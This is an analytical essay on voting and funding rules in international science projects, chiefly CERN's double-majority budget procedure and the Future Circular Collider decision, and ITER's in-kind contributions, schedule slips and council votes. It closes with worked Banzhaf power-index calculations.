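- Contributions would not rise with inflation from 1995 to 1997, and from 1998 would rise by 1% a year, against an assumed inflation rate of 2%.
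- Financial recommendations would need a new double majority.

In *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge*, Foà, CERN's research director, put the hosts' extra money at about 200 million francs. Foà also wrote that, under the terms, the laboratory expected to shrink its staff from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years. To stay within the frozen budget, the council planned to build the collider in two stages, starting with a lower-energy machine in 2004 and completing the full one in 2008. The council would reconsider by the end of 1997 if countries outside CERN had promised enough money to build it in a single stage.

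The German term continued a discount that the council had granted in December 1992, after German unification. CERN's *Draft Resolution on the Contribution of Germany* justified it under the convention's clause on special circumstances and cited the German delegation's November 1994 letter about financing the collider. The formula would still produce an ordinary German share, but Germany could pay less than that until the end of 1998.

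The documents give different figures for the share of contributions that the new double majority required. CERN's draft resolution, which went to the Scientific Policy Committee on 12 December and to the Committee of Council, a preparatory body, on 15 December, set it at two thirds. The council adopted the final version on 16 December, and CERN's announcement that day gives 70%, as do Foà, writing the next month, and the present rules. The council evidently adopted 70%, so the threshold rose in the last days or hours of the negotiation. The change was modest, since opponents now needed just over 30% of contributions to block a budget instead of just over 33%. Germany, with 22.5%, could now do so with a partner contributing a little under 8%, whereas under the draft it would have needed one contributing about 11%.

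CERN announced the procedure as new, but the draft describes it as a replacement for the 1991 resolution. The large contributors therefore already had some form of voting test based on contributions for three years, and they still considered their protection too weak.

Germany and Britain got most of what they wanted without voting, because the collider could hardly go ahead without their money. They would have had this leverage under any voting rule. Unlike a one-off bargain, the double majority gave them a way to resist increases in the collider's cost after they had agreed to build it.

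The council had also considered a much stricter control. An earlier draft, CERN's *Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*, written for the June session, would have fixed each state's contributions five years ahead. Apart from adjustments for inflation, the council could have raised the figures only if no member objected, but could have lowered them with two thirds of the votes. This rule would have given a member the size of Estonia the same veto over higher spending as Germany, whereas the double majority reserves that power for states that pay a large share of the costs.

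### How the rule spread

The 1994 resolution covered the annual budget, the multi-year forecast that became the Medium-Term Plan, and the cost-variation index, which adjusts contributions for inflation. In November 1999 members of the Finance Committee asked how to interpret it, and a working group spent part of the next year clarifying the majorities, with the aim of "avoiding voting rules being open to controversy" (CERN 2000). The council revised the procedure as a result. The present distinction between contributions of the states present and contributions of all members may well date from this revision, because a figure of 70% alone doesn't specify whether absent members' contributions count towards the total.

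In June 2002 the council extended the money test, at the lower level of 51% of all contributions, to everything else the Finance Committee dealt with except contracts and the separate components of the cost-variation index. CERN's *Voting Rules* (2002) traces the proposal through two committees over the preceding months. The resolution gives enlargement as the reason. Several new members had joined in the 1990s, most with small economies, and more were expected. Each added a full vote to the count of states but very little to the budget, so the large contributors' share of the votes kept falling while their share of the cost hardly changed.

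The resolution also lowered a member's percentage in the money count to match any reduction in its contribution or any part of an earlier contribution it had left unpaid. A state with a reduced contribution therefore had less weight in the Finance Committee but kept its full vote in the council.

The extension was supposed to last until CERN finished building the Large Hadron Collider. The collider started up in 2008, but the 51% test is still in force. CERN's *Two Hundred and Fourth Session of the Council* (2021) reports that the council approved a working group's recommendations on voting in September 2021. The terms of reference that took effect a year later apply the 70% test to large projects that need separate approval. The council kept the option of revisiting the procedure for such projects once it had worked out how to govern a future global project.

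### Programmes that members can decline

The convention has another way to deal with unequal enthusiasm among member states, though CERN has made little use of it. Since 1971, it has allowed the council to divide the laboratory's work into programmes and each state to choose which to join. A state must join at least one programme that belongs to the basic programme. It pays only for the programmes it joins, and only participants vote on a programme's internal matters.

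Launching a programme requires the votes of two thirds of all the members. Where the convention requires that majority for a matter directly related to a programme, the majority must also include two thirds of the programme's participants, so outsiders cannot redesign a project that others are paying for. The council can set a minimum period of participation and a limit on spending during that period, and can then change either one only if no participant votes against the change. This gives a state that joins early some assurance that its partners will stay and that spending will not grow out of control. If a programme closes with a deficit, the participants cover it in proportion to their contributions.

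The amendments that introduced these rules date from when CERN was planning a large new accelerator, a 300-gigaelectronvolt proton synchrotron, that some members might not want. But in December 1978 the council merged the parts of the basic programme. It added the Large Electron Positron Collider to the merged programme in 1981 and the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. With a single basic programme, a state cannot refuse to pay for the main accelerator and remain a member.

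This spreads the cost of each machine over everyone, including states whose physicists might have preferred something else. A government with doubts cannot opt out of a single machine, so it has to bargain or leave. Germany and Britain might have haggled less in 1994 if they could have declined the collider and kept their other work at CERN. The other members would then have had to build it with far less money, which is presumably why they had said in April of that year that they wanted it in the basic programme.

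### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now faces a much larger decision of the same kind. The proposed Future Circular Collider would be a ring about 90 kilometres long, compared with 27 for the present tunnel, and would begin by colliding electrons with positrons to study the Higgs boson. The first phase would cost about 16 billion euros, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*. That is about twelve years of all members' contributions at their present level. Private donors, including the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, have pledged 860 million euros, around 5% of the total.

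On 22 May 2026, in Budapest, the council adopted CERN's *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026), which makes this machine the preferred successor to the Large Hadron Collider but does not approve its construction. According to CERN, the management must first develop a funding plan with the members, the associates, other countries and the European Union, so that the council can decide by 2028 whether to build it. The council will also take account of public consultations in France and Switzerland, which would host the tunnel.

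The members have kept this question separate from routine spending. When the council approved a draft budget in June 2024, CERN recorded the understanding that the next phase of study for the collider would need its own decision. In December 2025 the director-general reported on individual talks with each member about approval, funding and governance, and the council discussed possible governance models in closed session, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025).

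So far the large contributors have supported the scientific plan without committing to pay for it. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, the sixth-largest contributor, fully endorsed the resolution, and CERN described the council as united. But Feresin (2026) wrote in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that the scientific case was settled and the funding was not. Even Canelli (2026), a vice-president of the council, wrote in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that the project was far from guaranteed to go ahead. In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still predicted difficult negotiations over the money.

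If the members split the collider's full cost of 16 billion euros by the 2026 contribution scale, Germany would owe about 3.3 billion, Britain 2.4 billion, France 2.1 billion and Estonia 27 million. The real plan will differ, since part of the money should come from CERN's normal budget and from outside, but the proportions among the members would be similar. If CERN made the collider an optional programme and Germany stayed out, Britain's share would rise from 15.1% to 18.9% and its bill to 3.0 billion. Other hesitant states would then have more reason to stay out.

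If the collider goes through the procedure for separate projects, the Finance Committee can recommend it only with the votes of 17 states that together provide 70% of the contributions of the states present. If everyone attends, Germany cannot block the recommendation alone, but it can with Britain, France or Italy. If the committee refused twice, the council could override it with the votes of 17 states. Those states would be trying to build a 16-billion-euro machine with partners who had twice declined to recommend it, so an agreement by consensus, with side payments as in 1994, seems much more likely.

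### Whether open, civilian research explains equal voting

Large payers may accept a single vote each because CERN does only civilian research and makes the results public. More votes would therefore not give a state earlier or fuller access to the findings, and a state with few votes would not have to fear that others might use the findings against it. Members can also withhold information whose disclosure would harm their security, so they expose little by joining.

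This point has some merit. The disputes of 1986, 1991 and 1994 were about cost, not about who could have access to the results. A laboratory whose work had military value would probably have had to settle access as well, and a government is unlikely to let 24 others decide by equal votes who receives something it considers dangerous.

But the research was just as open when the large payers demanded the money tests, so openness did not make them content with equal voting. Some of the benefits are also private. France and Switzerland had to offer extra money partly because a host gains from having the laboratory on its territory, and in the House of Lords debate the opposition's first practical question was how British companies would profit. CERN has separate rules for sharing out contracts. Politics has also affected CERN despite its civilian purpose. In December 2023 the council resolved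 to end CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, after a series of measures that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

How widely the funding is spread may matter as much as the subject of the research. CERN's largest member pays a fifth of the budget, while the United States began with 61% of Intelsat. A state that pays a fifth needs partners under almost any voting rule, so it gives up less by accepting one vote. A government paying 61% of a particle laboratory's budget would be unlikely to accept one vote, however freely the laboratory published. CERN has always combined open research with fairly dispersed funding, so we cannot tell from its history which of the two made equal voting acceptable.

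A state that left CERN would lose its vote, its claim to contracts and its part in running the laboratory, but its physicists could still read the papers, because CERN publishes its results. This makes a large contributor's threat to leave more believable than it would be in a project that reserved its results for members, and gives the small states another reason not to outvote that contributor.

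## Paying in equipment: ITER

Unlike CERN's members, who give the laboratory's managers money to spend, ITER's members spend most of their contributions themselves. They have components made at home and ship them to the south of France. The ITER council therefore controls only a minority of the spending, and the central organisation depends on seven separate buyers for parts that have to fit together.

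### Who pays what

The negotiators agreed in principle that Europe, as host, would pay 50% of the construction cost and the other six members 10% each, which adds up to 110%. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) includes the negotiators' final report, under which Europe would initially pay five elevenths of the estimated cost and each of the others one eleventh. If the project needed more, the council could unanimously call for an extra tenth of the original estimate, split in the same way. This would bring Europe's total to half of the original estimate and each other member's to a tenth.

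| Member | Construction cost | Components to supply (2006 plan) | Cost of operation and closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 33% | 34% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 16% | 13% |
| United States | 9.1% | 8% | 13% |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia, each | 9.1% | 8% | 10% |
| ITER itself, with members' cash | – | 11% | – |

Japan supplies about twice as many components as its cost share implies because it lost the contest to host ITER. By December 2003 the talks were deadlocked between a French site and a Japanese one at Rokkasho, and they stayed deadlocked until June 2005. To end the deadlock, Europe let Japanese suppliers make some of the components it had undertaken to provide, worth about a tenth of the construction cost. It also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. Each side put 339 million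 euros into joint fusion work in Japan. The negotiators' draft rules gave Japan no extra votes during construction as compensation for losing the site.

ITER says that members make nine tenths of all contributions in kind. That matches the planned split for components alone, but the construction estimate also covered management, support and research, which members fund largely in cash. With these included, components made up about three quarters of the planned value. The Commission's 2006 figure of more than 80% for the in-kind share also counted the staff members lend to ITER.

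### A fixed credit for each component

The negotiators divided the equipment into about 90 packages and set a value for each in advance, using an accounting unit worth 1,000 US dollars at January 1989 prices. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) puts the same unit at 1,690 euros in 2016 prices. The construction phase was valued at 3,577,700 units, of which each member other than Europe owed 325,245.

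A member earns the agreed credit as ITER accepts completed stages of the work and then the finished component, regardless of what the member spent. A magnet part therefore earns the same credit whether an Indian or a Japanese factory makes it, and members do not have to audit each other's costs or argue about exchange rates.

The United States supplies ITER's central solenoid, the stack of magnets in the middle of the machine. It earns a credit of 39,600 units for this, worth about 67 million euros at 2016 prices, which covers 12.2% of what it owes for construction. If the magnet ended up costing 155 million euros, an invented figure, the United States would still earn 39,600 units and still owe 285,645 units in other components, staff and cash. It would also have spent 88 million euros more than its credit is worth. The table compares this with what would happen if ITER bought the magnet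 itself and shared the overrun.

| Who pays the extra €88 million | The United States supplies the magnet | ITER buys it with members' cash |
|---|---|---|
| United States | €88 million | €8 million |
| Europe | nothing | €40 million |
| Each of the other five | nothing | €8 million |

If the magnet cost only 50 million euros, the United States would keep the 17 million it saved. A supplier thus has a strong reason to control its costs, and the other members are protected from its mistakes. But the supplier also has a reason to make the cheapest part that meets the specification and to resist any improvement it would have to pay for.

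Fixed credits work less well when ITER's own engineers change the design. Under the draft rules of 2006, a member could ask the council for a remedy only if the changes had raised its costs above a set threshold. The member also had to prove the increase and show that it could not absorb the extra cost. In 2015 the council set up a Reserve Fund to cover such costs, financed by the members in proportion to their construction shares. If a design change caused 33 million of the 88 million euro American overrun in the example and the fund repaid that amount in full, Europe would pay 15 million of it and every other member, including the United States, 3 million. The American overrun would fall from 88 million to 58 million.

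A member that cannot deliver a component has to give ITER enough money to buy it, including the cost of taking over the work, rather than the value listed for it in 2006.

This system makes ITER's total cost in money hard to establish. The credits record how much of the agreed work each member has done, while each member pays the actual bills in its own currency. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors estimated that Europe's contribution would cost 25.8 billion euros, 4.2 billion more than before (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Dividing that figure by Europe's 45.5% share would not give the cost of the whole machine, since the other members' parts may have overrun by more or less than Europe's.

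### What the council decides

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* sets out the decision rules in Article 6. The following decisions need unanimity, so a member that pays an eleventh of the construction cost can block them as easily as Europe can:

- the appointment, replacement or extension of the director-general
- the total budget for each phase, and the range within which yearly plans may adjust it
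- changes to the cost shares
- the main management structure and the number of staff
- the staff rules and the rules for managing money and components
- new members, recommended treaty amendments and cooperation with outsiders
- loans and guarantees, policy on peaceful use, compensation for damage and waivers of immunity
- the council's own rules of procedure, including the distribution of votes

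The members must try to reach consensus on everything else, including the yearly budget, senior appointments below the director-general, the accounts and technical documents. If they fail, they vote. A weighted majority can therefore adopt the yearly budget over a member's objection, but only within a total that the member has already accepted.

The treaty requires members' voting weights to "reflect their contributions" and leaves the numbers to the council's rules of procedure. The adopted rules do not appear to be public. The votes below come from a draft of the rules in the negotiators' final report, and the council may have changed them before adopting the rules.

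| Member | Construction: cost share | Construction: votes | Operation: cost share | Operation: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 3 (33%) | 34% | 6 (30%) |
| Japan and the United States, each | 9.1% | 1 (11%) | 13% | 3 (15%) |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia, each | 9.1% | 1 (11%) | 10% | 2 (10%) |
| Needed to pass a decision | | 6 of 9 | | 11 of 20, from at least four members |

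The Commission explained in 2006 that the system respects contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member". During construction, this leaves Europe with a voting share 12 percentage points below its contribution share. The other six members together hold exactly the six votes they need to outvote Europe. Only votes in favour count towards the threshold, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

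Europe has more protection on safety and licensing, where no council decision is valid without its consent. In return, if the French authorities significantly change their rules after ITER first applies for its licence, Europe has to pay for any material increase in construction costs, unless the change follows from international standards.

The council also needs the consent of the members concerned before it can move a component from one supplier to another, so a majority cannot take work away from a member that is late with it.

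### Seven domestic agencies

Each member supplies its parts through a domestic agency, a public body or office that it sets up or designates. For every component, the agency and ITER sign a procurement arrangement that fixes the technical requirements, delivery dates, quality checks and the credit the member receives. The agency then usually chooses a manufacturer and signs the contract. ITER helps assess the bidders and monitors the work through field teams of its own staff based in the members' territories.

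Because members contribute equipment, ITER's director-general has a great deal of responsibility but little direct authority. The director-general answers for the safety of the plant under French law and for the quality of every component. But the manufacturer's contract is with a member's domestic agency, which gets its money from a government or, in Europe's case, largely from the EU budget. ITER can refuse a bad part, but it cannot itself order the manufacturer to stop work or hold back a payment unless the agency has agreed to hand over technical control. The negotiators also allowed agencies to agree to hand over purchasing in exceptional cases.

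Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, has its own voting system. Fusion for Energy (2009) listed 70 votes on its governing board. Euratom, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had five each, and the smallest states had one each. The EU budget supplies about 80% of the European contribution, France supplies about 20%, and the other members pay small membership fees. Euratom thus provides most of the money but has about 7% of the votes. In 2017 the Commission said that these limited voting rights hindered its supervision of the agency and that it also relied on audits and reporting duties.

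When a design problem affects parts supplied by two agencies, ITER must reach an agreement with both. The agencies answer to different governments and may have to consult their own boards. If ITER bought the parts itself, it could change both contracts on its own authority.

### Why the members wanted to make the parts themselves

Members could spend most of their contributions at home. Between January 2008 and December 2015, organisations in at least 20 EU countries received about 750 contracts and 150 grants, worth around 3.6 billion euros, through Europe's participation in ITER. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, said in July 2026 that investment by Russian companies and research teams made up 90% of the country's contribution (Мулько, 2026, *Фальков отметил объединительную роль проекта ИТЭР в отношениях между странами*). A finance ministry is probably more willing to pay domestic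 factories than to send the same sum to France.

The members also wanted their industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the 2006 allocation divided difficult work among many of them. Six members make the superconducting cable for the toroidal field magnets, the large D-shaped coils around the chamber. Six also make parts of the inner wall that faces the hot gas. One or two factories could probably have produced either item with less coordination, but most members would then have learned nothing about making it.

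The negotiators described the allocation as "technically feasible and managerially rational" and said it took account of each party's "capabilities and priorities". These aims conflict, because a manager would want few suppliers and simple boundaries between their work, while a government planning its own fusion industry would want some experience with every important part. The plan for the vacuum vessel was a compromise that gave Europe and South Korea the main sectors, India the shielding inside the walls, and Russia and South Korea the ports (the openings for equipment).

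ITER's members share the project's information equally, so a country can read about a component without making it. But the manufacturer also learns things that don't appear in any report, such as how a weld distorts a large steel structure as it cools. Governments therefore have a reason to want the manufacturing contract as well as the documents.

### The 2013 assessment and the reforms of 2015

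The members signed the treaty based on a design and cost estimate from 2001, and the negotiators allowed ten years for construction. Soon after work began in 2007, it was clear that the estimate was wrong. In 2010 the council adopted a new plan to finish construction in 2020. This plan also relied on an immature design, and by 2012 the project was late and over budget again.

The treaty requires an independent management assessment every two years. The 2013 assessors criticised the poor leadership of ITER's top management. They recommended that the council replace the director-general early, simplify decision-making, and strengthen the project culture and awareness of nuclear safety.

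The Commission also identified a problem with incentives in its 2017 account. ITER's central engineers kept changing the design and had too little reason to stop, because the domestic agencies had to pay for most of the consequences. Europe suffered most because it was constructing the buildings for everyone's equipment, and a change to a component could require changes to the building around it. By December 2015, Fusion for Energy put the overruns on its in-kind contributions at more than 2 billion euros.

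The council chose a new director-general in November 2014, who took office in March 2015 and centralised technical decisions:

- An Executive Project Board began to supervise technical matters across ITER and the agencies.
- Joint teams of ITER and agency staff took charge of the vacuum vessel, the buildings and the cooling plant that keeps the magnets at very low temperatures.
- The Reserve Fund gave the director-general a limited pot of money to spend on design changes.
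- Two deputy directors-general replaced the previous seven, of whom each member had supplied one.

The reforms left the domestic agencies and the credit system in place. The Commission thought that formally revising the treaty would be complicated and would probably cause further delay, so the members worked within the existing text. The 2015 assessors found that leadership and cooperation had improved, and reported that the project was meeting nearly all its construction milestones.

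The most striking change was in who made the vacuum vessel. Europe had agreed to make seven of the vessel's nine sectors and South Korea the other two. Some companies in the European consortium had serious, prolonged technical and organisational problems. In June 2016 the council moved two of Europe's sectors to ITER, which delegated them to the Korean agency. This eased the pressure on Europe's schedule, but it came nearly nine years after the treaty took effect and needed the consent of Europe, the member losing the work.

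### The schedule of 2016

In November 2015 ITER's managers proposed to delay first plasma from 2020 to 2025. First plasma is a brief test in which the machine produces hot, electrically charged gas for the first time. The managers also asked for twice as many staff and more cash, including about half a billion euros from Europe by 2020. The council rejected the plan and appointed a group of reviewers.

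The reviewers found the sequence of work logical and most of the cost estimates credible. They mainly objected that the plan had no spare time or money, so it could not absorb any serious problem. They recommended building the machine in stages. In June 2016 the council endorsed a staged schedule, with first plasma in December 2025 and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full fusion power, starting in 2035.

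The new schedule had no explicit reserve of time either. The members had asked for a reliable date but accepted the earliest one that was technically possible. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending Decision 2007/198/Euratom* (2018) acknowledges that the schedule assumed the project could deal with all its major risks. A US Department of Energy review had already concluded in January 2017 that the schedule needed 24 months of contingency.

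The members' budgets also affected the schedule. The EU had capped its spending on construction at 6.6 billion euros up to 2020, in 2008 prices. To stay within this limit, Europe delayed components that the first test did not need. The ITER Council approved the new costs in 2016, subject to confirmation by the members' budget authorities, but the EU's governments did not authorise the Commission to give final approval until April 2018.

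The table lists the successive plans. The cost figures use different price years and cover different periods, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

| Plan | Expected start | Full fusion fuel | European cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 design, treaty of 2006 | After about ten years of construction | – | €2.7 billion for construction, in 2008 prices |
| 2010 | 2020 | – | Cap of €6.6 billion up to 2020, in 2008 prices |
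| 2016 | First plasma in December 2025 | 2035 | About €7 billion more for 2021–2035, in 2008 prices |
| 2024 | Research with deuterium in 2035 | 2039 | €25.8 billion, as estimated in 2025 |

### Defects and the schedule of 2024

In November 2022 ITER disclosed defects in two kinds of large component. Corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, the panels that keep heat away from the magnets. The edges of the first vacuum vessel sectors also did not match their specified shape, so workers could not weld them together without repairs. South Korea had supplied both the shields and those sectors. In 2023 the assembly teams lifted out a module they had installed the year before. The French nuclear regulator had meanwhile withheld permission to continue assembling the vessel.

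ITER's managers presented a new schedule in June 2024. *ITER Council presents updated project baseline* (2024), from the Polish plasma research institute IFPiLM, reports that they attributed the delay to the pandemic and to the technical difficulty of novel components. Experiments with deuterium, the step before full fusion fuel, would begin in 2035, according to Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024). ITER would install more of the machine and start with more useful research instead of hurrying to a brief first plasma. Its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, put the extra cost at about 5 billion euros.

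The project has kept to this plan so far. ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of schedule and under its expected spending in both 2024 and 2025. The teams placed the fifth of the nine core modules in May 2026. They installed the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and Europe delivered its last vessel sector by early October. The seventh module followed in late November. This progress is measured against dates that ITER set in 2024, after it had added several years to the programme.

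### How much delay came from splitting the work

The Commission's account of the delays up to 2016 lists several causes, but not how many years each one added. A rough way to sort them is to ask whether a single organisation that bought everything itself would have avoided them.

Such an organisation would have avoided much of the trouble over design changes, because it would have paid for its own changes and could have altered several contracts at once. It would also have used one scheduling method. ITER had to combine the domestic agencies' dates into one plan, even though European and American planners had added an allowance for risk and the Asian agencies had largely assumed that everything would go well. The organisation could also have moved the two vessel sectors to another manufacturer without asking the first manufacturer's government.

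A single buyer would still have faced the engineering problems. Nobody had made a vacuum vessel of this kind before, and the same factories might have made the same errors under a central contract. The design was immature when the members adopted the 2010 plan, so it would have changed under any purchasing system. Splitting the work made these changes slower and more expensive.

The problems caused by regulation and the pandemic were largely unrelated to the purchasing system. Stricter safety requirements after the Fukushima accident of 2011 added to the cost and delay of the buildings. The pandemic would have disrupted factories and travel under a central buyer too, although a buyer with fewer suppliers might have recovered faster. The regulator's intervention in 2022 is harder to classify because it partly concerned how ITER would assemble parts that did not match their specifications.

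The assessors reported better coordination under the reforms after 2015, but the schedule slipped by years again. This suggests that poor coordination explains more of the delay before 2016 than of the delay after it. CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in the year set by its 1994 plan, but it already had the tunnel and forty years of experience with accelerators, so comparing it with ITER cannot isolate the effect of central purchasing.

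ITER defends its model by saying that members are paying for industrial capability as well as a reactor. Their firms and laboratories learn to make parts that later fusion plants will need, and many of them would have been left out if a central buyer had chosen the cheapest bidder. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inefficiency, but it does not show that six members each needed to make the same cable. The defence also depends on the members later building fusion plants. The European Commission published a strategy on 2 December 2026 that aims to have the rules and finance for Europe's first commercial plants ready by 2034, a year before ITER expects to start experiments with deuterium.

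Paying in equipment also makes members hard to replace. Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) reports that Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said in December 2026 that the project could not go on without Russia. Russia bears an eleventh of the construction cost and would have one vote in nine under the draft rules, but its position depends much more on components that, by Bécoulet's account, no other member makes.

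## Calculating who can pass and who can block a decision

A government can work out what its votes will be worth before it signs a treaty. For a project with seven members this takes about an hour by hand, and the answer can differ a lot from the voting shares. A negotiator should go through five steps for each kind of decision:

1. List every member's votes.
2. Write down the threshold, and how abstentions affect it.
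3. Find the smallest groups that can pass a decision.
4. Find the smallest groups that can block one.
5. Count how often each member's vote changes the result, across all combinations of the other members' votes.

The draft ITER rules that the European Commission published in 2006 give Europe three of the nine votes during construction. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* instead puts the EU's votes at 45% and each other member's at 10%, which is close to the cost shares. The difference affects whether Europe has a veto. If votes followed cost and decisions needed two thirds, Europe would have one, because the other six members bear only 54.5% of the cost. Under the draft it has no veto, because six votes are enough to pass a decision and the other members hold six.

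With the draft's votes, Europe and any three partners can pass a decision. Without Europe, all six other partners have to agree. Europe and any one partner can block a decision, as can any four partners without Europe.

### The Banzhaf index

These lists show what each group can do, but not how often a particular member's vote decides the outcome. The most common measure of that is the Banzhaf power index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had described the same idea in 1946.

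To calculate it, set one member aside and write down every combination of yes and no votes that the others could cast. With n members there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, which makes 64 for ITER. The member is decisive in a combination if the proposal passes with its support and fails without it. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, defines the index of member i as:

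$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_n}$$

Here ηᵢ is the number of combinations in which member i is decisive, so the index is that member's share of all decisive votes. Dividing ηᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead gives the absolute index, which is the probability that the member is decisive if each other member votes by tossing a coin.

Under ITER's draft construction rules, a proposal fails if fewer than three of the six members other than Europe vote yes, and passes if all six do, however Europe votes. Europe is therefore decisive when three, four or five of them vote yes, which can happen in 20 + 15 + 6 = 41 ways. South Korea is decisive when Europe and exactly two others vote yes (10 ways), or when Europe votes no and the other five all vote yes (one way), so its count is 11. The seven counts add up to 41 + 6 × 11 = 107. Europe's index is therefore 41/107, or 38.3%, and South Korea's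 is 11/107, or 10.3%.

The first four rows of this table assume, for illustration, that ITER's members vote in proportion to their construction shares, which are five elevenths for Europe and one eleventh for each of the others. The draft does not provide for such weighted voting.

| Rule | Europe decisive (of 64) | Each other member decisive (of 64) | Europe's index | Each other member's index | Combinations that pass |
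|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shares, more than half | 62 | 2 | 83.8% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Cost shares, at least 60% | 57 | 5 | 65.5% | 5.7% | 45% |
| Cost shares, at least two thirds | 42 | 10 | 41.2% | 9.8% | 33% |
| Cost shares, at least 75% | 22 | 10 | 26.8% | 12.2% | 17% |
| Draft construction votes | 41 | 11 | 38.3% | 10.3% | 34% |
| Draft operation votes | 35 | 15 | 28.0% | 12.0% | 38% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1% |

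Europe's share of the votes is the same in the first four rows, but its index falls from 84% to 27% as the threshold rises. With a simple majority, Europe needs only one of its six partners, so it nearly always gets its way. At two thirds it needs three, but it also gains a veto, since the other six cannot reach the threshold without it. Of the thresholds available with these shares, two thirds brings Europe's index closest to its 45.5% share of the cost.

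The last column covers all 128 combinations of the seven members' votes and shows how easily the council can act. Under unanimity every member has the same index value, but only one of the 128 combinations passes, which a negotiator who looks only at the index might miss.

### Votes that add no power

Under the draft rules for operation, Japan and the United States pay more than China and so have three votes each to its two, but all three have the same index.

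This happens because a decision needs 11 votes from at least four members. Europe has six votes, and together with any three partners it has at least 12. Without Europe, any five of the other six members have enough votes and any four have too few. In both cases, it makes no difference which partners they are. If the rule had required 11 votes but no minimum number of members, Europe, Japan and China could have passed a decision together, while Europe, China and India would have fallen one vote short. Japan would then have been decisive in 16 combinations and China in 10, instead of 15 each. The drafters probably wanted to stop Europe from passing decisions with only two partners, but the four-member requirement also removed the advantage of the extra votes that some of those partners hold.

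China's voting share falls from 11% during construction to 10% during operation, while its power index rises from 10.3% to 12%. The threshold also changes, so the smaller share does not explain the gain. But a member can gain power from a smaller share even when the threshold stays the same. Petróczy cites a 1978 proof by Fischer and Schotter that this is possible in every weighted voting system with at least seven voters. Another study in the same review found that 38 countries gained voting power from an amendment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) rules that cut their votes.

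A member can also have votes but no power. Luxembourg had none in the council of the European Communities from 1958 to 1972, when decisions needed 12 votes out of 17. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Since all the other members had even numbers of votes, their votes could never add up to exactly 11, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

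The IMF, which has 191 members, also shows that two members with the same power index can differ in their ability to block a decision. The United States has 16.49% of the votes on its board of governors and Japan has 6.14%. Petróczy calculates that at a 50% threshold the American index is 23.26% and the Japanese one 5.54%. At the 85% threshold for major decisions, both are 2.90%, although the United States can block a decision alone and Japan cannot. The indices are equal because coin tosses hardly ever produce a majority as large as 85%, and when they do, the majority is almost never large enough to pass a decision without Japan's 6%. In a real vote with nearly everyone in favour, Japan could object and lose. The search for blocking groups therefore has to come before the index calculation, which cannot replace it.

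Petróczy suggests adjusting the threshold when governments cannot agree to change the votes. For the IMF, a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring members' power closest to their voting shares. But only about a quarter of all combinations of members could then pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, had also found that the Banzhaf figures change considerably with the threshold.

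### CERN's two counts

At CERN the negotiator has to go through the steps twice, once counting member states and once counting their financial contributions. This table uses CERN's 2026 contribution scale and assumes that all 25 members attend and vote yes or no.

| Finance Committee decision | Smallest group that can pass it | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, more than half of the states | 13 states, paying as little as 12.5% | 13 states, paying as little as 12.5% |
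| Budget, two thirds of the states | 17 states, paying as little as 22.7% | 9 states, paying as little as 5.8% |
| Budget, 70% of the money | The six largest payers, with 70.2% | Germany with Britain, France or Italy |

A budget recommendation needs the support of enough states and a large enough share of contributions, so the nine smallest contributors can block one even if every other state supports it. Contract awards require no minimum share of contributions, and the committee can meet with only 13 states present. Seven votes are then enough to award a contract, and they could come from the seven smallest contributors, which together provide 3.5% of the budget.

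Some of these results depend on very small differences. Germany and Italy together pay 30.08%, so they can block a budget recommendation by a margin of 0.08 percentage points, or about a million francs a year. A slight fall in either country's share at the next revision would end their ability to do so. Britain and France together pay 28.04% and cannot block one alone. They could with Austria's 2.12%, but not with Denmark's 1.87%. The test counts only the contributions of the states present, so if Spain missed the meeting, Britain and France would account for 30.2% of the remaining contributions and could block the budget alone.

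In CERN's council, where each state has one vote, every member's Banzhaf index is 4%, whether it pays 20% of the budget or 0.2%. When a decision needs two thirds of all members, about 5% of the possible combinations of members can pass it. Calculating the index for the Finance Committee's double test would mean checking nearly 17 million combinations for each member, which a short computer program can do.

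### What these figures leave out

Members often vote in blocs, so a negotiator should repeat the calculation with the alliances that seem likely. Suppose that Japan, South Korea and the United States always voted together in ITER's council during construction. This hypothetical bloc would have three votes, the same as Europe, and the two together could pass anything. Europe would be decisive in half of the combinations instead of 64%, and China, India and Russia would each be decisive in 12.5% instead of 17%, even though each member would have the same number of votes as before.

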